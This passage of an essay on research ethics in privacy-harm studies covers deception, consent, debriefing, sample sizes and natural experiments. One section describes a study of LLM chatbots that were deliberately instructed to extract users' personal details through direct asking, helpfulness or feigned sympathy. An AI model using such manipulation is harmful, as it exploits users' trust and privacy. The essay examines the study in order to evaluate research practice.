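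The partner's name was also what made the ad disturbing. Asked afterwards about each detail, 81 per cent of participants said they would be uncomfortable with an ad that used their partner's name, compared with 55 per cent for their own first name. In interviews, people said a partner's name seemed hard for an advertiser to find out. Leaving the name out would have spared the bystanders, but would probably have weakened the effect the researchers were trying to produce.

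Other bystanders were better protected. One of the 43 questions asked for the participant's mother's maiden name, and another asked for the full name of their closest friend, which 41 per cent of participants gave. These names were discarded with the rest of the answers.

### When participants know everything

Researchers can avoid deception by telling people exactly what will happen to them. *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) took this approach in ten Finnish households that had volunteered. The researchers installed video cameras with microphones, and logged the use of computers, smartphones, televisions and shop loyalty cards. Over the year-long study, the twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

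The surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one of the twelve participants, according to a university press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). One household dropped out after six months because the loss of privacy had become unbearable. Computer logging disturbed people as much as the cameras did. On a standard scale, however, nobody's distress was comparable in severity to depression or alcoholism.

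This counts against the claim that consent removes the harm. The participants had agreed to be observed, but people can agree to something they do not want, and they can misjudge beforehand how living with cameras for a year will feel. They were harmed, though it is difficult to say that anyone wronged them.

The participants' concerns stopped growing after about three months, but by then almost all of them had changed what they did at home, some by hiding from the sensors and some by doing certain things elsewhere. Oulasvirta said that this made the home fragile, because any unexpected social event could upset the new arrangements. The Baltimore Times took the plateau in concern to mean that privacy "may not be so valuable after all", but the changes in behaviour suggest otherwise. If people report less distress because they no longer undress in their own living room, the harm is now to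 their habits rather than their mood, and a questionnaire about stress will not detect it.

The study had only twelve participants and no control group, so the size of these effects can't be estimated from it. Its results probably understate how strongly most people would react, because those who would hate cameras the most are unlikely to answer an ad for such a study. Participants also knew who was watching and could make it stop, which is seldom true of surveillance by a company or a government.

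### Consent when the purpose is hidden

People in a deception study can still agree to the procedure. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) told participants only that they would talk to a chatbot and give feedback on the experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of twelve chatbots. Three were ordinary, and the other nine had instructions to draw out personal information by asking for it directly, giving useful help first, or being sympathetic and supportive. The final sample was 502 people, about 42 for each chatbot.

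The chatbots built to collect information got much more of it than the ordinary ones. More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to the information-collecting chatbots disclosed something personal, compared with 24 per cent of those whom the researchers gave a form and promised a more personalised chat in return.

These participants had agreed to a conversation and chose what to type, but they had not agreed to talk to something designed to extract their personal details. Zhan and colleagues say that telling them would have severely biased the results, presumably because people would have been more guarded. They call their approach a "very mild form of deception", which is a fair description of the risk, since the models ran on the university's own computers and no outside company received the data. But they withheld the information participants would have used to protect themselves.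 In a memory experiment, by contrast, a researcher might conceal that there will be a test at the end, but few people would refuse to take part if they knew.

People have consented to the activity but not to the intrusion if knowing the study's hidden purpose would have led them to refuse or to act differently to protect themselves. Researchers can partly address this by disclosing what they can. Hanson and colleagues warned people in the recruitment text that the study would ask for identifying information, without saying how they would use it.

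Their participants had also agreed to deception in advance. Prolific asks its members whether they are willing to join deception studies, and the researchers showed their study only to people who had said yes. This partly respects people's choices, because those who object to being misled can stay out. The experiment can still work, because participants know that some study may deceive them but not which one or how.

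This kind of general consent covers the deception better than the distress. Someone who ticks the box may expect a trick question in a psychology test, not a text message from a stranger that names their wife, and their consent can't cover her. People who don't mind deception may also differ from those who do, and they may watch for it. About a third of the people who saw the banner immediately suspected that it was part of the study, although the filter may not have been the reason.

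Consent must also be freely given, and some of these participants needed the money. One told Hanson and colleagues that taking part was risky and that they were doing it only because they were "flat broke". Another was waiting for a disability claim to go through and saw no point in checking who was behind a survey. Neither seems to have felt able to refuse, though both consented.

### Phishing students without asking them

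In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent deceptive emails to students there without their prior consent. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) studied phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. The researchers used public information from social networks to find out who was friends with whom. Some students then got a message that seemed to come from a friend, and a control group got the same message from an invented stranger at the university. Both messages led to a website that asked for the student's university password.

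Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72 per cent) entered their real password. In the control group, 15 of 94 (16 per cent) did. The researchers checked the passwords through the university's login system and did not store them.

A full committee reviewed the experiment and waived the consent requirement because it judged that telling students beforehand would have spoiled the result. US rules allow this only if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk. The experiment arguably met that condition, since students get real phishing emails all the time. The same reasoning makes one more online tracker look harmless, which is a weakness in the standard.

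Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz (2006), in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, describe ethics and accuracy as conflicting aims in such studies. An ethical experiment exposes nobody to risk, but the more visibly safe it is, the less it resembles a real attack. The university in Indiana might have eased this conflict by asking students in September to consent to a fake attack at some point during the year. By April, most would probably have stopped thinking about it. The sample would have been less representative, but the students would have had a choice.

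The experiment also affected people who received no deceptive email. The researchers used the names and addresses of 810 students, out of 1,731 participants, as the supposed senders. When friends asked them about the messages, some of these students thought that a virus had infected their computers, and may have changed their passwords and installed antivirus software for no reason. A programming error garbled the messages sent to another 260 students, so the researchers learned little from that part of the experiment, although it intruded on those students as much as on everyone else.

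### What debriefing does

The Indiana researchers sent a debriefing email to everyone involved and set up a blog for anonymous comments. The published version of *Social Phishing* (2007) reports that the blog had 440 posts after three days, most of them supportive, and that the campus support centre received 30 complaints. Some students were furious, calling the experiment unethical or illegal and demanding that the university fire or expel the researchers. Others were convinced, even after the explanation, that somebody had hacked their email accounts.

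Thirty complaints among 1,731 people is a poor measure of how many were upset. Hundreds of students had fallen for the attack, but nobody on the blog admitted it, and people who are too embarrassed to admit something anonymously are unlikely to ring a support centre about it. The supportive posts don't show that most participants approved either, because the student newspaper and the technology site Slashdot had drawn other visitors to the blog. Some of these outsiders abused the students who had complained, which was a new harm caused by the debriefing, and the researchers eventually shut the blog down.

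In the study of personalised ads, debriefing seems to have mostly helped. Many participants were relieved to learn that the ad came from researchers and that no unknown company was tracking their relationship. Others were annoyed with themselves, including one who said of trusting Prolific, "I acted dumb and revealed a bit too much."

The difference depends largely on what people had believed until then, because debriefing relieves those whom the deception had frightened but can upset those whom it had reassured. Many participants in the chatbot trial had probably been reassured. Nobody who talked to a supportive chatbot reported discomfort, and they trusted it about as much as others trusted an ordinary one. One participant compared it to chatting with a friend. The debriefing then explained that the researchers had designed the chatbot to obtain personal information. Zhan and colleagues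 report in detail how people felt about the chatbots, but not how they felt after learning this.

Discomfort had prompted the other participants to protect themselves. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given a chatbot false details. Of these, 33 had been talking to one of the two blunter kinds and only four to a supportive one. Participants who didn't notice the intrusion learned of it only from the debriefing.

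The case for not debriefing participants is weak when the researcher still holds information about them. Breuer, Weller and Kinder-Kurlanda (2023), in *The Role of Participants in Online Privacy Research*, say that participants should ideally be able to decide about the use of their data once they know the true purpose. People can't make that decision about a study they don't understand. The case is stronger when a participant is content and the researcher has kept no data, because the truth may only hurt. Even then, silence spares people only if they never hear about the study from someone else, and they may, because researchers usually publish their studies.

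Debriefing cannot make the original consent informed, and someone who would have refused has still taken part. Debriefing is better seen as something researchers owe people after deceiving them than as a replacement for asking first.

It also matters whether a researcher debriefs participants in person. Bhalerao and colleagues distinguish discomfort, which can be part of a worthwhile interview, from distress, when a researcher should pause, offer help or stop. A researcher who is face to face with a participant can tell the two apart. In the study of personalised ads, researchers could do this for 25 people, while the other 280 read the explanation on a screen.

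### Taking the data back

After the debriefing, Zhan and colleagues let participants leave the study and withdraw their data without penalty. The researchers explain why they removed each of 98 people from the original 600, and none of the 98 had withdrawn. Either nobody accepted the offer, or the 600 already excluded those who did. In the Indiana study, seven people asked the researchers to exclude them. Chapman and colleagues made a similar offer in their survey of privacy incidents, and nobody accepted.

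The numbers may be this low because people don't mind, or because by the end of a paid online study they click through whatever is left. Either way, offering the choice has very little effect on accuracy. Even if a "friend" had tricked all seven of the Indiana students, counting them would have left the success rate at 72 per cent.

Withdrawal matters more in a small study, where the people who leave may be the ones with the most to report. The Finnish household that quit had reacted most strongly of anyone in the sample, so the findings from the second half of the year come only from people who could bear the cameras. Leaving also couldn't restore the privacy the household had lost over six months, since a right to withdraw data only limits what researchers do next.

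Participants may also agree to more than is good for them. In the chatbot trial, they consented to the possible release of their conversations after anonymisation. The researchers later found that removing names and addresses was not enough, because anyone searching LinkedIn could identify a person from a few dates and job changes. Participants could hardly have judged this risk when they signed the form, before the conversations had taken place. The researchers decided not to publish the conversations, even though this means others can't check the analysis against the originals.

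One participant had told a chatbot the names, addresses and occupations of several siblings, along with childhood memories. Keeping the transcripts private protected the siblings too. Only the participant had the right to withdraw, and it would have helped the siblings only if the participant had thought of them.

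## Limiting how many people are exposed and how badly

Debriefing people and letting them withdraw do not reduce the exposure itself. To reduce it, researchers can borrow three principles that William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959 for experiments on animals, which cannot consent. The sociologist Matthew Salganik adapts these principles, known as the three Rs, to people in Bit by Bit's *Replace, Refine, and Reduce*. Replacing means using a less invasive method instead of an experiment where possible, refining means making the exposure as harmless as possible, and reducing means involving as few participants as possible.

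Salganik uses the principles to suggest changes to an experiment Facebook ran on its users' moods, but they apply to any study that might harm people who did not choose to take part. But replacing an experiment usually makes it harder to be sure about causes, because events outside a researcher's control seldom divide people as randomly as a coin toss. Refining or reducing an experiment keeps the random assignment, but the researcher may measure a milder harm than the one regulators asked about, or miss a rare one.

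### Exposing fewer people

Researchers had a reason to keep experiments small when every extra participant cost money, but online an extra participant costs almost nothing. Researchers used to calculate a study's power mainly to check that the study was big enough. Salganik argues in Bit by Bit's *Making decisions in the face of uncertainty* that they should now also use the calculation to check that the study is not too big.

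Suppose a search engine wants to know whether ads based on people's health searches make them search less about their health, which would be a chilling effect. The number of health searches per month varies between people with a standard deviation of 10, so the variance is 100, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a fall of one search. The formula from the fraud study applies, with V as the sum of the variances in the two groups:

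n = 7.85 × V / δ² = 7.85 × (100 + 100) / 1² = 1,570 people per group

The company could show the ads to a million people just as easily, but 1,570 is enough.

The number can be lower still if the researcher knows how people behaved before the study. Some people look up symptoms every day and others hardly ever do, and most of them will carry on as before. If the correlation between one month's searches and the next is r, then adjusting for the earlier month leaves a variance of (1 − r²) × 100. A correlation of about 0.71 removes half of the variance, and half of the participants with it:

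n = 7.85 × (50 + 50) / 1² = 785 people per group

This saving is realistic: Bit by Bit reports that three experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, achieved a reduction of about 50 per cent. The book also describes a simpler version, comparing how much each person's behaviour changed, but this can increase the number of people a study needs. The variance of the change is 2(1 − r) × 100, which is larger than the original variance of 100 when the correlation, r, is below 0.5.

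The researcher can also expose fewer people by enlarging the control group. With three unexposed people for every exposed one, about 520 people would have to see the ads, instead of 785, to get the same precision.

Both methods require more data. The first needs a month of everybody's health searches from before the study, and the second needs records on about 2,100 people in total instead of 1,570. Adjusting for what happened before the study would also do little for a study of identity fraud, because knowing who escaped fraud last year helps little in predicting who will be a victim this year.

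A small study can also miss serious harm to a few people. If the ads caused one user in 500 to stop looking for medical help, a group of 520 would include about one such person, which would barely change the group's average.

In an earlier edition of Bit by Bit, Salganik suggested that if a study needs an enormous number of people, the effect may be too small to justify the risk. This advice suits much of psychology, but the fraud calculation showed that slight harms can be large in total and that detecting them requires harming the most people. A researcher who follows the advice may have to study slight harms by other methods.

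### Stopping early

The researcher has to choose a sample size before knowing how large the harm is. If the harm is much larger than expected, the study can end early. Experimenters must be prepared to stop if continuing is likely to cause injury or distress, according to *New Issues for New Methods*, an article about standards for experimental philosophy.

Checking the results repeatedly makes a researcher more likely to see harm where there is none. The course notes *Robust experimental design* explain that stopping whenever a result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, and otherwise collecting more data, must produce false alarms more than 5 per cent of the time. With five evenly spaced checks, the rate is about 14 per cent. A stricter threshold of about 1.6 per cent at each check brings the rate back to 5 per cent. But to keep the same power, the study must then allow for up to about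 23 per cent more people than a study with a single analysis at the end, so it will expose more people if the harm is small or absent.

Harm in a drug trial is usually a side effect, so stopping because of it leaves the main question unanswered. In a study of privacy harm, the harm is the main question, so a researcher who stops because of it already knows that the practice is harmful. But the estimate of how harmful will be less precise, and probably too high because studies are more likely to stop early when chance has exaggerated the effect. This is a problem for a regulator who wants to weigh the harm against a benefit.

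A researcher who only wants to protect the participants can stop the study on much weaker evidence and report that the result is inconclusive. But no stopping rule helps with harms that appear after the study ends.

Salganik also suggests copying medicine's staged trials, which test a drug's safety on a few people before many receive it. His example in Bit by Bit is Encore, which measured internet censorship by making people's browsers request websites that governments might have blocked. Its researchers could have started in countries with a strong rule of law. But one of the main worries was that a request might bring the police to someone's home, and a safe trial in Norway would have been weak evidence about that risk under a dictatorship.

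Encore's researchers eventually limited their requests to Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, which browsers contact all the time in ordinary use, and stopped requesting the sites of banned political groups. This greatly reduced the risk to participants, but the project could no longer find out whether governments were blocking those groups' sites.

### Turning a leak into a loss of 60 cents

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, went further and replaced the harm of a data leak with a small loss of money. They offered 610 people recruited online a choice between two baskets of products. The standard basket was worth 20 coins (40 cents), and one personalised by an AI system was worth 35 coins (70 cents). To get the personalised basket, participants had to submit three facts about themselves. Some were asked for their gender, age and income range, and others for preferences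 measured earlier, such as their attitude to risk. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins (60 cents) more for another product.

The researchers told some participants that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, and others that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. Comparison groups submitted their demographic details and faced the same extra charge with the same probabilities, but a lottery triggered the charge instead of a leak. If people avoided the leak more than the lottery, the charge could not explain the difference.

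When participants were told the risk was 30 per cent, about half chose personalisation, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the risk was uncertain, 56 per cent of the lottery group chose personalisation, compared with 42 per cent of those who risked a leak of their preferences and 34 per cent of those who risked a leak of their demographic details.

Someone who cared only about the average payoff would have had no reason to refuse the personalised basket. It was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins at a 30 per cent risk, and 20 at 50 per cent, the same as the standard basket. Erlei and colleagues suggest that uncertainty made people pessimistic, so they expected to gain little from personalisation and even a mild dislike of leaks was enough to put them off. Each group had only about 100 people, so the result for the stated risk is weak evidence that people don't mind a leak if they know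 its probability.

The substitute leaves out most of what makes a real leak frightening. No stranger read the data, the loss was a known sum, and it was over by the end of the session. Erlei and colleagues expect that people would react more strongly if other humans could see their data. Some of the original harm remained, since participants reported stronger feelings of betrayal about a leak than about losing the lottery. The experiment shows how the threat of a leak affects a choice, but because the researchers set the size of the loss, a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much real leaks harm their victims.

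Even in the laboratory, people chose personalisation for themselves rather than being randomly assigned to it. Those who had suffered a leak were more likely to choose it again in a second round, and Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have become used to leaks or resigned to them. But only people who had chosen personalisation in the first round could suffer a leak, so they may have liked it more to begin with.

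### Asking other people first

To make a study milder, researchers need to know what people will object to, and they can guess wrong. *Anticipating Experimental Risks Using Surveys* (Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014) describes a way to find out. Researchers show a description of the planned experiment, no longer than 350 words, to people who will not be in it. They ask them whether they would want someone they cared about to take part, and whether the experiment should be allowed to go ahead.

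The first such survey led the researchers to abandon a study. They already had approval to email a few hundred victims of password breaches and ask how they felt about scientists using their leaked passwords. But more of the survey's respondents were worried about these emails than about scientists using every victim's leaked passwords.

In July 2014 Schechter and Bravo-Lillo tested the method on five real experiments. They presented these as hypothetical to 3,539 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One was the phishing experiment at Indiana University. Of all respondents, 47 per cent would not want someone they cared about to be in it, and 31 per cent thought it should not go ahead. One respondent wrote that they would contact the friend who seemed to have sent the email, and that the friend would probably worry or delete the account. Something similar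 happened to some of the students whose names the Indiana researchers had used.

These figures may be too low. In *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern* (2014), Schechter and Bravo-Lillo acknowledge that their descriptions did not mention the lack of consent.

For a milder experiment, which showed people fake security warnings, the researchers could compare survey responses with the views of actual participants. Among survey respondents who had not heard of Facebook's mood study, 7 per cent disapproved of the warnings experiment. Of the 764 participants, 3 per cent said it should not go ahead, and another 3 per cent preferred not to answer. The survey therefore predicted participants' views fairly well and, if anything, overstated their disapproval. But the participants had signed a consent form, so the comparison is little help in judging how well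 a survey would predict reactions to an experiment without one.

Nearly unanimous approval in such a survey can't replace the participants' own consent, because a survey can estimate how many people would refuse but not which ones. Researchers can identify those people by asking each participant to sign a consent form. Even for the fake warnings, 14 per cent of respondents would not have wanted someone they cared about to take part. Half would have wanted it and the rest had no preference, but neither group can give a researcher permission to include people who would refuse.

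Medicine has a related problem when patients cannot decide for themselves. *The ethical inadequacy of uninformed surrogate consent* concludes that people who know nothing about a patient's values should not decide whether to enrol that patient in research. Survey respondents don't even know who the participants are.

The law accepts something like an advance survey in one setting, which is some US research on emergency patients who cannot consent. USC's *Planned Emergency Research* explains that researchers must first consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from, and inform the public. The patients must also have a life-threatening condition, and the research must have some prospect of helping them directly. People in a privacy experiment, by contrast, can usually answer if asked, and they have nothing to gain from having their data exposed.

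The answers also depend on who responds. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, note that people with the most negative attitudes to research are the least likely to take part in studies of those attitudes. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, asked 499 American social media users to rate four real experiments, and found that liberals considered them more acceptable than conservatives did. *Toward a Separate Ethics of Political Field Experiments* raises a more basic objection: public beliefs about experiments are intuitions, and researchers still need principles for deciding how much weight to give them.

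A survey therefore gives better grounds for stopping a study than for permitting one. Strong objections are a good reason to redesign the study, although Salganik notes in Bit by Bit that it is unclear how to use the answers to choose between designs. The people who object to the new version still have to be asked.

Redesigning a study to make it more acceptable to survey respondents can also change what it measures. Facebook's mood experiment hid some posts from users' feeds. Among respondents who had not heard of it, 24 per cent would have forbidden it, but only 14 per cent would have forbidden a version that only added cheerful posts. That version could not have shown whether gloomier feeds worsen people's moods. If researchers ran only the experiments the public liked, they would learn most about the mildest harms.

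Another risk is that the survey reveals the experiment to future participants. In the 2014 survey, 135 respondents said they had already been in the experiment with fake warnings, so people who read about a planned deception could easily end up in the experiment later.

The public may care less than Salganik does about the number of participants. Straub and colleagues asked people which features of a study mattered most to how concerned they were. Whether participants were aware of the study was extremely important to 38 per cent, and the number of users studied to only 16 per cent. This makes sense if secretly experimenting on people wrongs them, because a smaller study still wrongs each person in it.

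### Keeping less data

A study can also harm people through the records it creates. Taylor and Eckles advise researchers to check whether they need sensitive data, and to remove identities from whatever they keep. Hanson and colleagues did better still in their study of personalised ads, where the software deleted participants' answers and recorded only whether each person had answered.

People seem to care what researchers do with their passwords. In Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's survey, 47 per cent of respondents would not have wanted someone they cared about to take part in the Indiana experiment, in which researchers checked students' real passwords. The figure was 28 per cent for an experiment in which researchers tricked people into typing a password but did not collect it. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but some respondents said that the Indiana students could never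 be sure what had happened to their passwords, and one feared that hackers would steal them from the researchers.

Collecting less data requires researchers to decide in advance what will matter. If the search engine in the earlier example stored only the number of health searches each person made, nobody could find out later that people had stopped searching for HIV tests and started searching for diets, because the total might be the same. Deleting data early prevents other researchers from checking the analysis and anyone from measuring harms that take years to appear.

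Researchers usually separate identities from answers by giving each participant a random code and storing the answers under it. They keep the list matching codes to names elsewhere, preferably with a different person, so that someone who steals the answers does not get the names. This works well for ratings and counts but, as the chatbot trial showed, poorly for conversations. Destroying the list is safest, but then the researchers can no longer contact participants who turn out to need help, or remove the data of those who change their minds.

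### Protecting people outside the study

These safeguards mainly protect participants. McDermott and Hatemi (2020), in *Ethics in field experimentation*, argue that the rules of research ethics have the same limitation because they were written for controlled settings. Social scientists now run experiments on whole societies, often without consent, and routinely do not follow up with the people they harm.

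Brown University's *Field research has changed, and so should ethical guidelines, Brown professor says* (2020) lists some examples of field experiments. Researchers studying voter turnout used racially charged mailers and visits from fake candidates, and are said to have changed election outcomes. Other researchers gave money to some poor people and withheld it from others, and some of the people in these studies became homeless or suffered more domestic violence. Rose McDermott, the Brown professor, still considers large field experiments valuable, and wants universities, journals and professional associations to set new standards for them.

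Some of these charges are hard to assess. Nobody can know that an experiment changed an election without knowing who would have won otherwise. People whom a study did not give money are no worse off if they would never have received it anyway, unless somebody took away their existing support. But a fake candidate who sways a close race affects every resident, including those who never heard of the experiment, and participants' consent forms could not cover that.

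McDermott and Hatemi propose a new principle, which Watson Institute's *Ethics in Field Experimentation* (2020) calls "respect for wider communities". But the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide that Taylor and Eckles summarise, already asks researchers to consider the risks to everyone with a stake in a study. The harder problem is identifying those risks, since effects that spread through a network are difficult to predict and researchers often do not measure them.

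In a privacy study, the people most at risk are usually those who live with a participant or appear in their messages. Researchers can recruit whole households and ask every adult for consent. They can then assign everyone in a household to the same group, which keeps exposed people from affecting a partner in the control group.

This requires more participants if partners tend to behave alike, because the second partner then adds less information than a stranger would. With a correlation of 0.3 between partners, after adjusting for past behaviour, the study of health searches would need 30 per cent more people, or about 1,020 per group instead of 785. The study would also exclude every household in which one person refused, and couples who disagree about privacy may be the ones a leak would hurt most.

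Ignoring bystanders can also distort the results, as it would in the fraud study. Carlson (2019), in *Field Experiments and Behavioral Theories*, argues that field experiments are a poor way to test many theories of individual choice, because other people's reactions get mixed into the result. Suppose an employer tells a random half of its staff that it reads their email, and those employees warn the others. Everyone becomes more careful, so the researcher underestimates the effect, which has reached twice as many people as planned.

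Researchers would find effects on bystanders more often if they had to report on those effects. Innovations for Poverty Action's *A Call for Structured Ethics Appendices in Social Science Papers* proposes that papers include an appendix on the ethical questions the researchers considered. For a privacy experiment, the appendix could state how many bystanders the data described and whether anyone checked what happened to them.

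## Measuring harm through invented people, past leaks and victims' reports

All the experiments described so far exposed someone to something, even if only the loss of 60 cents. A researcher who wants to avoid exposing anyone can invent the people, study a leak that has already happened, or ask people about harms they have suffered or expect.

### Fictitious consumers and real thieves

In 2017, FTC staff tested whether anyone uses personal details that leak onto the internet. They invented about 100 consumers and gave each a common American name, an address, a phone number, an email account, a password and a way to pay, such as a credit card. They posted these details on a public website where hackers share stolen data, on 27 April and again on 4 May, and recorded attempts to use them until 10 May.

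The staff made it hard to steal anything. Most of the passwords were wrong, and the accounts with correct passwords also required a second proof of identity. The staff set up the cards and payment accounts so that thieves could buy little or nothing with them.

*Tracking the Use of Leaked Consumer Data*, by Yeung and Salsburg, reports one unauthorised attempt to use the accounts in the week before the first posting, 119 in the week after it, and 1,108 in the week after the second posting. Attempts began an hour and a half after the first posting and nine minutes after the second. Over the two weeks, thieves tried to charge $12,825.53, including $2,697.75 at a clothing website.

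The test had no control group, since the staff posted every invented consumer's details, but it hardly needed one. A real person's data may have leaked many times, so it is hard to tell which leak led to a theft. The invented consumers' details had never leaked before, so the quiet week before the posting is good evidence of what would have happened without it. This is also why 100 invented people were enough, while the earlier fraud study needed 7,600 real people to detect a small rise in a crime that was already happening.

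The comparison between the two postings is less reliable. A Twitter bot that looks for leaked passwords announced the second posting but not the first, which might explain why attempts rose ninefold. But the staff had also changed the format and the time of day, and some thieves may still have been working through the first list.

The attempted charges come to about $128 per invented consumer, which could be more or less than the harm a real leak would do. One thief tried to buy the same item 22 times in a row, each time with a different payment method. If the first attempt had worked, the thief might have stopped there or gone on to something bigger. Consumers also don't bear all of these losses, since US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50.

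The database contained no Social Security numbers, so the test shows little about thieves who open new accounts in other people's names. It also cannot measure victims' worry or the time they spend dealing with banks, because the consumers were invented.

The thieves were research subjects who had not consented. Dan Salsburg, who presented the study with Tina Yeung, told them from the stage, "You were part of a study." They have little reason to object, because they chose to break in and the study did them no harm. The email providers, card companies and shops that had to deal with the attempts have slightly more reason.

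### Job applicants who did not exist

Researchers can also use invented people to study how others treat someone after learning something private. In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) studied whether employers look applicants up online and then discriminate based on what they find. In 2013 they answered 4,183 American job advertisements, sending each employer an application from one of four invented men, chosen at random.

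The four men had equivalent résumés but different Facebook profiles, which presented one as Muslim, one as Christian, one as gay and one as straight. The résumés did not link to the profiles or mention these traits, so an employer would learn about them only by searching for the applicant's name. The researchers had tested possible names on 496 people to make sure the names alone did not suggest a religion or sexual orientation.

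The gay and straight candidates did equally well, with invitations to interview from 10.7 and 10.6 per cent of employers. The Christian candidate got invitations from 12.6 per cent and the Muslim candidate from 11.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not show that employers treated the two alike, because the study was too small to detect a gap of that size. In the formula from the fraud study, V is about 0.208 for these two rates, and the gap before rounding is 1.68 percentage points:

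n = 7.85 × 0.208 / 0.0168² ≈ 5,800 employers per candidate

Acquisti and Fong sent about 1,045 applications per candidate, enough to detect a gap of about 4 percentage points. They couldn't easily have sent more, since they had already applied for every opening that met their criteria.

The gap may also be small because most employers never looked. Using statistics from Google and LinkedIn, Acquisti and Fong estimate that at least 10 per cent of employers searched for the candidate, and more likely about 29 per cent. If the 1.68-point gap is real, and employers who did not search treated both men alike, then it comes entirely from those who did search:

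gap among employers who searched = 1.68 / 0.29 ≈ 5.8 percentage points

A harm can therefore look slight on average and still be serious wherever someone actually uses the information.

In counties with a high share of Republican voters, 22.6 per cent of employers invited the Christian candidate and 6.3 per cent invited the Muslim one. In Democratic counties the rates were almost the same, at 12.1 and 12.4 per cent. A later version by Acquisti and Fong also reports significant bias against the Muslim candidate in Republican areas. Each employer heard from a randomly chosen candidate, so the difference in profiles probably caused the gap in those areas. But nobody can randomly assign a county's politics, as Carnegie Mellon University noted when it announced the results, so something else about these places may explain why the gap was so much larger there.

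No real applicant lost an interview because of his religion, but the experiment burdened other people. About 467 employers tried to arrange an interview with a fictional candidate, and some of those invitations might otherwise have gone to real applicants. The researchers agreed with their review board to leave out companies with 15 or fewer employees, to spare them the work of vetting him. Leaving them out may have made discrimination look rarer than it is, because the smallest employers are exempt from the federal law against it.

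The researchers also based the invented men partly on real ones. They downloaded the public Facebook profiles of 15,065 members of a college network, looked for men who called themselves Muslim, Christian, gay or straight, and reused details such as their interests and favourite quotations. These profiles were public, but someone who tells his classmates his religion has not agreed to its use in a study of discrimination.

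A missed interview can't hurt an invented applicant's feelings or career, but an invented applicant also can't act to protect himself. A real Muslim applicant might delete his Facebook profile before applying. Whatever he loses by doing so is also a harm caused by discrimination, and this experiment does not measure it.

### A comparison group when everyone was exposed

Past leaks affect real people, and the researcher is not to blame for them. A leak that exposes some people and not others, for reasons outside the researcher's control, is a natural experiment. But a large breach often exposes everyone at once, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Turjeman and Feinberg faced this problem in *When the Data Are Out* (2024), a study of a severe breach at a dating site for people seeking extramarital affairs.

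Turjeman and Feinberg compared users with people who had joined earlier and had reached the same stage of membership before the breach. People tend to use a dating site less over time anyway, so comparing users' behaviour before and after the announcement would not have isolated its effect.

Suppose the announcement came when one group had been on the site for five weeks. They had sent ten messages each in their fifth week, and sent five each in their sixth. An earlier group had gone from ten messages in their fifth week to eight in their sixth, with no breach. Two of the five missing messages would then probably have gone missing anyway:

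effect of the breach = (5 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −3 messages per person

The comparison works only if the two groups would have behaved alike without the breach. If the site had recently run an advertising campaign that attracted less committed users, the later group would have lost interest faster anyway.

The groups also must not affect each other. They reached the same stage at different times, so the later group's reaction to the breach could not change what the earlier group had already done. But Turjeman and Feinberg acknowledge that the exposed users may have influenced one another. Someone who gets no replies on a dating site has less reason to keep writing, so fewer replies may explain part of the fall in messages.

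After the announcement, users became less likely to search the site or send messages and noticeably more likely to delete their photos, their main way to avoid further identification. By the third week, activity showed signs of returning to normal.

This is good for the company, but reveals little about what happened to the users. The site's records can't show whether a spouse found out or a blackmailer got in touch. Some people may have returned because staying away would not undo the damage. People in the Finnish study of home surveillance also seemed to settle down, but only after changing how they lived.

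### Laws that took effect at different times

Breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when their data has leaked, allow another comparison because American states adopted them at different times. California's came first, in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), used these differences to estimate the laws' effect on identity theft.

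In a simple example from the article, Colorado had adopted a law and New Mexico had not. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If reports in Colorado would otherwise have risen by as much as they did in New Mexico, then:

effect of the law = (89 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83) = −8 reports per 100,000 people

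However, two states may not follow the same trend. In the full study, Kesari compares each state with a weighted average of states without the law, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the state's figures before the law.

By this method, a basic notification law reduced reports of identity theft by about 5.6 per cent. A requirement to notify a state regulator reduced them by 9.6 per cent, and a requirement to disclose the theft of encrypted data together with its key by 11.5 per cent. Reports rose by about 5 per cent where companies had to disclose even breaches they considered low risk.

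These estimates measure the effects of laws, not how much harm a typical breach does. If they are right, some identity theft comes from breaches that a law can prevent or make less damaging. But a national company may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would make the states without the law a poor comparison.

Kesari also had to count reports instead of thefts. A letter about a breach might prompt people to report a theft they would otherwise have overlooked, which would make a useful law look harmful. Kesari considers this explanation for the 5 per cent rise but finds little evidence that notification increases reporting.

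Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Sullivan and Maniff, whose data ended in 2015, found that time limits for notifying consumers and rules on encrypted data were associated with more identity theft. Greenwood and Vaaler found that notification laws had no effect on identity theft. Kesari attributes the disagreements mainly to the choice of statistical method and the years covered. If those choices can change whether a law appears to reduce or increase identity theft, regulators should be wary of relying on any single estimate.

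Kesari puts a dollar value on the thefts by assuming that the victim of each one loses $1,300 and 200 hours of work at $28 an hour, for a total of $6,900. Lost time makes up about four-fifths of this, a loss that the FTC's invented consumers could not suffer. The figure includes nothing for fear or embarrassment.

### Does studying a leak repeat it?

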